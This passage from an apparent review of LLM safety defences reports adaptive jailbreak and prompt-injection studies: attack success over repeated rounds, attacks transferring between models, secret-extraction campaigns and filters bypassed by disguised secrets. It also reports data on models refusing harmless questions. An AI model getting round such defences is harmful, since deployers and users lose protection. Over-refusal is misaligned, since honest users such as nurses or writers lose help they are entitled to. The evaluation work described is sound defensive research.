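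The defences still helped under adaptive attack. With the layered defence, Llama failed on 11.7% of requests after ten tries, which is about half its failure rate on a single fixed prompt with no defence. With the same defence, Qwen failed on almost half the requests. The self-check uses the protected model's own judgement, so it may work much better on one model than on another.

Most of the layered defence's advantage on fixed prompts came from the self-check, which cut Qwen's ASR from 18.3% to 9.7%. Adding a reminder to Spotlighting gained only about two points. Spotlighting and Self-Reminder also failed on similar requests under adaptive attack. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past Spotlighting also got past Self-Reminder. The researchers didn't run the adaptive attack against the self-check alone, so its share of the benefit under that attack is unknown.

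An earlier design saved effort by applying the defence only to messages that a classifier had flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on that design.

The attacking model was small, and nobody told it which defence it faced. A stronger or better-informed attacker would probably do better.

### Fifteen rounds against newer models

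Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, ran a similar test on commercial models. They built 21 tasks in which an attacker controls part of what a model reads, such as an author's reply in a set of paper reviews. The attacker was a language model that had up to 15 rounds and could see the earlier responses, while the defending model started each round afresh. A program checked whether each response broke a rule of the task.

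Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in a total of 945 contests. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won after a given number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

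Counting only the first round would have made all three models look almost perfectly safe. The first-round rates may slightly understate the models' vulnerability, since an attacker with 15 rounds can use the first to explore. The later rates are not an upper limit either, because attackers were still finding new successes when the contests ended.

On three of the tasks, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history won none of 36, although they also had 15 tries. Bayoumi and colleagues seem to have found that seeing the replies made little difference. When they hid the replies from their attacker on 100 requests, its successes fell only from 72 to 70 against undefended Qwen and from 48 to 41 against the layered defence.

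The two controls hid different information from the attacker. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker could still see its earlier prompts and that they had failed, so it could try something new. In the other study, the attacker couldn't see even its earlier prompts and may have kept trying similar ones. Terse refusals would therefore do little to stop an attacker who keeps a record of failed prompts.

Attackers also won less often against models that had the earlier rounds in their context: 17 of 54 contests, compared with 31 of 54 against models that started afresh each round. The attacker's instructions were the same in both cases. Resetting the chat after a suspicious message may therefore make the next attack easier.

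Jain and colleagues tested a prompt-based defence, a paragraph telling the model to trust the earlier, main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Across six tasks, this cut attackers' wins from 110 to 70 out of 270. Wins fell from 23 of 90 to none on the two tasks where attackers mostly claimed false authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 on a task where the model had to protect another user's password. A specific rule can evidently hold up against 15 rounds of revised attacks on the problem it describes, yet do nothing about a different one. This rule would also be risky in an application where the attacker's text could come first.

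### What repeated tries add up to

Suppose a defence lets through 2% of attacks and each try is independent. An attacker then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, and a 98% chance in 200. If the defence lets through 0.2%, those chances fall to about 10% in 50 tries and 33% in 200.

Real tries are not independent, partly because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. If tries succeed 4% of the time for half of an attacker's goals and never for the other half, the average success rate is still 2%. But after 200 tries at each goal, the attacker has achieved only about half of them, instead of the 98% expected if tries were independent.

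Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the results matched the formula for independent tries. The average over all requests rose more slowly on most models, roughly as

−log(average ASR) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

where *k* is the number of tries, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The average rises slowly because a few very hard requests hold out for a long time. Llama 3 8B had no such requests, and its average rose much faster.

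Developers would like to predict the result of a thousand tries from a small test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a formula that assumes the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After many tries, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded is proportional to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of tries and α describes how common the hardest requests are. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve that share. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that real success rates follow such a simple law and proposes a different distribution, so predictions far beyond the number of tries tested are uncertain.

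An attacker who tries many times can succeed much less often than if each try were independent. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding assistant. An adaptive attack system from the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent tries with a 4.7% chance each would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten tries and 99% with a hundred.

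Learning makes an attacker's later tries better than the first. Attackers won 0.3% of Jain and colleagues' contests in the first round. With fifteen independent tries at that rate, they would have won 4.7%, but they won 11.4%. The 4.7% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only three first-round wins.

Repeating an attack may add almost nothing if the model gives the same answer each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends checking how many responses are different before counting each try separately.

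### Is it worth making attacks harder?

Defenders can reply that few products face an attacker with unlimited time. Most people who want to misuse a pharmacy bot will paste in something they found online, fail and give up. Bayoumi and colleagues state that their defence is meant to make attacks harder, not to prevent them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks, but they don't regard a defence as truly secure if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it.

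The argument is strongest for copied attacks. Of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen, only 7% also beat Llama behind the same defence in a single try. Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks three times against each model. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had beaten, but in only 12% on the other two. An attack written for a different bot will therefore usually fail, but one that has already beaten this bot will probably work again when another visitor copies it.

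Copied attacks work better when they move from a more robust model to a weaker one. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports the same tendency in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which covers more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones. A developer who chooses a cheap, weak model is therefore more exposed to copied attacks.

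It is less clear that prompts make a new attack take more effort. *TRACE* (2026) offers a way to measure this, by dividing the attacker's average effort per goal by the attack success rate and comparing the result with the same figure for the undefended model. If attackers average 10 tries per goal against the undefended model and succeed on half the goals, each success takes 20 tries. If a defence raises the average to 40 tries and cuts the success rate to 20%, each success takes 200 tries, ten times as many.

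Nasr and colleagues' results imply a much smaller increase for Spotlighting and sandwiching. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search needed a median of 13 tries with no defence and 14 with either one. On MetaSecAlign, the median didn't change. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting raised it from 58 to 73.5, and fewer searches succeeded. These medians leave out failed searches, but almost none failed on the three models other than GPT-5 Mini.

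Other defences may delay a leak for longer. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, had an attacking model send ten messages a round to a bot with three secrets in its system prompt. The attacker and the bot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The first serious leak came after 49 rounds (about 490 messages) with plain rules against revealing credentials, 84 with delimiters, 247 with a stated ranking of instructions, and 277 (about 2,770 messages) with security rules at both ends of the prompt. The undefended bot revealed all its secrets in the first campaign of 25 rounds.

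The order of those defences is uncertain because the study reports only one long campaign for each. Even if two defences had the same small chance of failing in each round, one would last at least 5.7 times as long as the other (the ratio of 277 rounds to 49) in about 30% of comparisons. The study also comes from Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, with a co-author at the University of Michigan.

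Deep and colleagues found that output filtering was the only defence that never failed, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the filter blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, and the scoring program checked for leaks in much the same way. A reply that disguised the secret could have got past both. Attackers in the SaTML contest beat filters of the same kind this way, so the lack of recorded leaks is not good evidence that such a filter is safe.

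The value of making an attack harder depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If the pharmacy allowed each visitor 20 tries, a defence that let through 2% of independent attempts would have a 33% chance of failing against a visitor who used all 20, compared with 4% for a defence that let through 0.2%. Without a limit, both would eventually fail. The limit makes the better prompt worth having, but the pharmacy can enforce it only if it can recognise returning visitors.

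Attackers can also practise on a copy of the bot. The pharmacy's provider sells access to the same model to anyone, so an attacker could guess the system prompt, build the copy and make thousands of attempts that the pharmacy never sees. They would then need only a few tries on the real bot.

Attacks also become easier as attacking models improve. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, using 16 cooperating agents that tried to make a model take a harmless but irrelevant action. They switched off Google's separate injection defences and added none to the prompt. With 150 tries, the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash in 21% of cases when the agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and in 69% when they ran on the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

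Gemini 4 Argon was also the best defender. No weaker Gemini model beat it within 150 tries, but agents running on Argon itself succeeded in 13% of cases, and in 34% when they could use all 320 tries. Recent Gemini models let through less than 1% of the attacks people wrote in an earlier public contest. A defence that makes attacks impractical today may not do so after the next model release, even if the defence stays the same.

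### What a credible test reports

A test should state what the attacker wants, which text the attacker controls and what the attacker can see. Narisetty and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole design, including the defence, but can't change the model's weights or the software that enforces its limits. That is a sensible default, because prompts leak and many defences are public. A test can miss successful attacks if the attacker doesn't know the defence. MELON stopped about a quarter of attacks under that condition, but only 5% when the attacker knew how it worked.

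A defence should also be tested against strong attackers, preferably more than one. For each defending model, Jain and colleagues' three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests. People can also succeed where programs fail. On 29 cases that Nasr and colleagues gave to both, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. There were many participants, but the best individual who tried every case still succeeded on 75%.

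Attack success rates are more useful when a report gives them for several different numbers of attempts, alongside the undefended model's rates under the same attack. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a low rate is due to the defence, the model itself or a weak attacker. A test should also use an attack developed for the system being tested. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, new attacks written for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%.

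An average success rate can hide the results that matter most. CAISI tried five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to running a dangerous program, and found an average ASR of 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. Success rates varied widely between tasks, and the consequences varied even more. Models also have different weaknesses. In a larger follow-up by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the protected password in 30 of 60 contests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 3. When attackers forged reviewers' scores, they succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and against Claude in none.

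The judge should use a different method from the defence, and people should read a sample of the successes and failures. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automated attackers sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead of defeating the model's defence. Evaluators should also run the test more than once. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack on Qwen, the total number of successes stayed the same, but about a quarter of the individual requests switched between success and failure.

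Limits enforced by software also need testing against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an assistant's actions against a list of permissions. Progent cut the attack success rate on a small Qwen model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten attack aimed at the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging but limited, because they come from one weak model and a single attack template that wasn't optimised.

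Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes on a consumer graphics card to attack one request up to ten times. The pharmacy's developer could test the defensive prompt by running a similar attack overnight on a hundred requests that matter to the business, with and without the prompt, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. The test report should also include the results on harmless questions.

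## What do these defences cost honest users?

Over-refusal is the most obvious cost to people who mean no harm, but a defence can also make answers worse, slower or more expensive.

### Questions that only sound dangerous

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of them, 25 for each of ten types. One is "Where can I buy a can of coke?", which Llama 2 with its original safety prompt treated as a request for illegal drugs. Others are about how to gut a fish or build a weapon in Minecraft. *XSTest* also has 200 unsafe questions, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

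The researchers read the answers themselves. They counted a reply as a full refusal even if it offered an alternative, and as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with answering. A script that looked for stock phrases made mistakes. For example, GPT-4 answered a question about disposing of a dead hamster with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and the script scored this as a refusal.

XSTest soon became too easy for some models, such as Llama 3 70B, which answers nearly all of it properly. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated the writing of test prompts in *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and turned each into five versions meant to be harmless but still alarming. Three other models then voted on whether each version was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had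 refused. That selection makes the subset useful for comparing models, but refusal rates on it greatly overstate how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

Results can also mislead if researchers mix safe and unsafe questions. Wang and colleagues, who compared role and task prompts, report that one model refused 78% of XSTest and treat this as a sign of over-refusal. But they seem to have used all 450 questions, each wrapped in a jailbreak. A model that judged every question correctly would still have refused the 200 unsafe ones, or 44%.

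### What a safety prompt adds

Röttger and colleagues tested two open models with and without a safety prompt.

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Unsafe, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, no prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, original safety prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |

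The prompt raised Mistral's refusal rate by 64 percentage points on unsafe questions and about 9 on harmless ones, a trade-off many developers would accept. It raised Llama 2's by only 2 points on unsafe questions and by 24 on harmless ones. The unsafe questions contained no jailbreaks, so the prompt may have been more useful against real attacks. According to Röttger and colleagues, Meta dropped the prompt in response to their findings and other criticism.

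Some researchers suspect that models react to words such as "kill" without accounting for the whole sentence, and that a safety prompt strengthens this reaction. This fits the study behind Directed Representation Optimization, which found that safety prompts push harmless questions towards refusal along with harmful ones.

Cui and colleagues found that the trade-off depends on the model. With a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5 refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more of the hard harmless ones, apparently in percentage points. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%.

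In the same study, example refusals made GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B refuse more harmful prompts than any other defence tested, and also more harmless ones. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, which introduced In-Context Defense (ICD), dismisses the concern about refusing harmless prompts, but its evidence comes from general language tasks, not from questions that sound dangerous.

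A separate check can refuse either more or fewer honest users than a prompt does. In Yin and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-72B, both versions of SelfDefend's check refused more harmless requests than Self-Reminder did, while DoubtProbe refused fewer.

### Seven defences tested on both counts

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own defence with seven others that work while the model generates its answer. Some of these change how the model chooses tokens, and others adjust its internal states. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven kinds of attack, and the average share of harmless questions refused on XSTest and a similar collection, OKTest.

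| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| ROSE | 20.1% | 9.5% | 55.0% | 3.0% |
| Self-CD | 45.0% | 6.3% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.4% | 8.6% | 30.4% | 6.8% |
| Surgical | 24.3% | 17.6% | 60.0% | 4.8% |
| InferAligner | 28.1% | 19.5% | 34.1% | 6.6% |
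| CAST | 36.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 4.4% |
| AdaSteer | 8.1% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| TERM | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Developers using a chat API can't install any of these defences, so the table doesn't help them choose a prompt. It does suggest that a defence can add protection without adding needless refusals. When Cui and colleagues compared 32 undefended models, those that refused more harmful prompts almost always refused more harmless ones too (rank correlation 0.89). Yet on Llama, AdaSteer and TERM reduced both successful attacks and needless refusals. TERM's results come from its designers, who did not test it against adaptive attacks. It also raised the rate of needless refusals on some other models, for example from 2.9% to 7.4% on Qwen3-14B.

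The researchers also tested incomplete versions of TERM on Llama. Two of these still stopped about 94% of attacks, nearly as many as the full version, but they refused 78% and 83% of the harmless questions. The attack results alone would not have revealed this problem for honest users.

Over-refusal rates are hard to compare across studies. Dang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B with no defence refused 4.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, while Ma and colleagues report 9.6% and Chen and colleagues 19.3%. These gaps are larger than the effect of many defences, so the useful figure is how much the rate changes when a defence is added within the same study.

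### Effects on ordinary answers

Xie and colleagues ran ChatGPT on twelve standard language tasks with and without Self-Reminder. Six scores rose and six fell, mostly by very little. The largest change was a drop in accuracy from 72.90% to 69.03% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This drop was far larger than the variation between runs. The researchers think the reminder made ChatGPT more cautious, so it chose "neither" too often. A pharmacy bot with the same tendency might tell a customer that a leaflet is unclear when it advises against driving.

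Xie and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's added talk of responsibility could annoy users, and that their twelve tasks can't cover every kind of question.

The other main studies report similarly small effects on ordinary tasks. GLUE is a group of language-understanding tests, MT-Bench rates conversational answers out of 10, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Defence | Model | Test | Without | With |
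|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD, two examples | Vicuna | GLUE | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| ICD, two examples | GPT-4 | GLUE | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| ICD, two examples | Vicuna | MT-Bench | 6.68 | 6.59 |
| ICD, two examples | GPT-4 | MT-Bench | 8.89 | 9.24 |
| SafeEnd | Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest refusals | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| SafeEnd | Qwen2.5-7B | OKTest refusals | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Scenario Extrapolation | GPT-4o | MMLU | 78.2% | 82.0% |
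| Scenario Extrapolation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | MMLU | 71.7% | 76.8% |

SafeEnd's 0.2% increase on XSTest is negligible, since it amounts to half a question out of 250. Refusals on OKTest doubled for Qwen, though from a low rate. Rashid and colleagues attribute the higher MMLU scores to the extra reasoning in Scenario Extrapolation. They also state that news summarisation scores changed by at most 0.4 points, but their results show a fall of about 0.8 points for both Llama-3.3-70B and Claude.

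### Nurses, security engineers and novelists

Most of these tests would not detect harm to people whose work involves dangerous subjects, because GLUE and school mathematics problems contain few questions that sound threatening. A model could refuse every question about overdoses without lowering its scores.

Over-refusal collections come closer to measuring the cost to honest users, but XSTest consists of single English sentences with no earlier conversation. It therefore misses cases such as a nurse who describes a patient, lists several medicines and then asks which combination could be fatal. OR-Bench's judges were meant to remove anything harmful, so they probably removed many requests that are acceptable only from certain people, such as a security engineer who needs working attack code to test the company's own server.

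Fiction is also missing from much of OR-Bench. The model that rewrote the harmful requests repeatedly set them in films, so Cui and colleagues told it to avoid fictional framing. XSTest includes harmless questions about films and games. In the category that contains them, the safety prompt raised Mistral's full refusals from none to 28%. One refused request came from a director who wanted to blow up a fake hospital for a film. Röttger and colleagues accept that some such refusals may be worthwhile, because attackers often disguise requests as fiction. That may be true for a pharmacy's assistant, but refusing these requests would make a tool for crime writers much less useful.

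Averages can hide these groups even when a test includes them. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of XSTest's harmless questions overall. It refused none in seven of the ten categories, but 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details. If 2% of the pharmacy's customers ask about opioids and the bot refuses half of them, its overall refusal rate rises by one percentage point.

A developer can look for such failures by collecting questions from the people who will use the product and reporting the results separately for each group of users. People should also read the answers, since a defence can make them shorter or vaguer without causing a refusal, as the detailed prompt did in Lakera's Gandalf game.

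### Tokens, calls and waiting

Providers usually charge by the token, and customers notice delay. The table compares what the main designs add to one message. The delays for ICD and SafeEnd are measurements from their studies.

| Defence | Extra text | Calls | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 39 words | One | Very little |
| ICD, two examples | Two short exchanges | One | Up to 2% |
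| ICD, ten examples | Ten exchanges | One | About 0.3 seconds |
| SafeEnd | One short exchange | One | About 0.05 seconds |
| SelfDefend | A second copy of the message, plus the check | Two, in parallel | Little for most harmless questions |
| Intention Analysis | The analysis, plus the conversation again | Two | Time to write the analysis |
| LLM Self Defense | A copy of the draft, plus the check | Two | The full draft, then the check |
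| Scenario Extrapolation | Scenarios and planned responses, plus the request again | Three | Time to write both |

The number of calls affects token use more than the length of the reminder does. Suppose the pharmacy bot handles 100,000 messages, each with 2,000 tokens of rules and conversation. Self-Reminder adds about 50 tokens to each message, or 5 million in total. A second call for each message that resends the rules and conversation adds 200 million.

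Most of the delay comes from text the model writes before its answer. In one example from Rashid and colleagues, the scenarios and planned responses total 128 words, or roughly 170 tokens. Dang and colleagues' measurements imply that undefended Llama-3.1-8B wrote about 48 tokens per second on their hardware. At that speed, the customer would wait about three and a half seconds before the answer began. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge the longer response times and offer a version that combines the first two steps, though it stops fewer attacks.

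Checking the draft causes a similar delay. Chat services normally display an answer as the model writes it, but an application can't show a draft that it may have to withdraw. A 240-token answer would take five seconds to write at the same speed, and the check would start only after that.

### When almost everyone is honest

Even an accurate check will mostly block honest users if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 100,000 requests are harmful. A check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest gives these results:

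| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 blocked requests (4.3%) are harmful, so the pharmacy turns away about 22 honest customers for every harmful request it stops. For at least half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the check would have to catch the same 90 while wrongly flagging at most about 0.09% of harmless requests.

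Requiring two checks to agree before blocking a request would reduce false alarms. If both had these error rates and made their mistakes independently, they would block 81 harmful requests and about 40 harmless ones. But similar models often make the same mistakes, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

The 2% should come from the pharmacy's own traffic, because a rate measured on questions chosen to sound dangerous would probably be too high for a bot that mostly answers questions about opening hours. A small test can also make the rate look too low. Even if the check flagged none of 300 randomly chosen harmless questions, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, which would mean 999 wrongly blocked requests in this example.

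The harm from each mistake also depends on what the bot does next. A flat refusal could leave a worried parent without advice about an overdose, whereas an offer to connect the parent with a pharmacist would delay that advice slightly.
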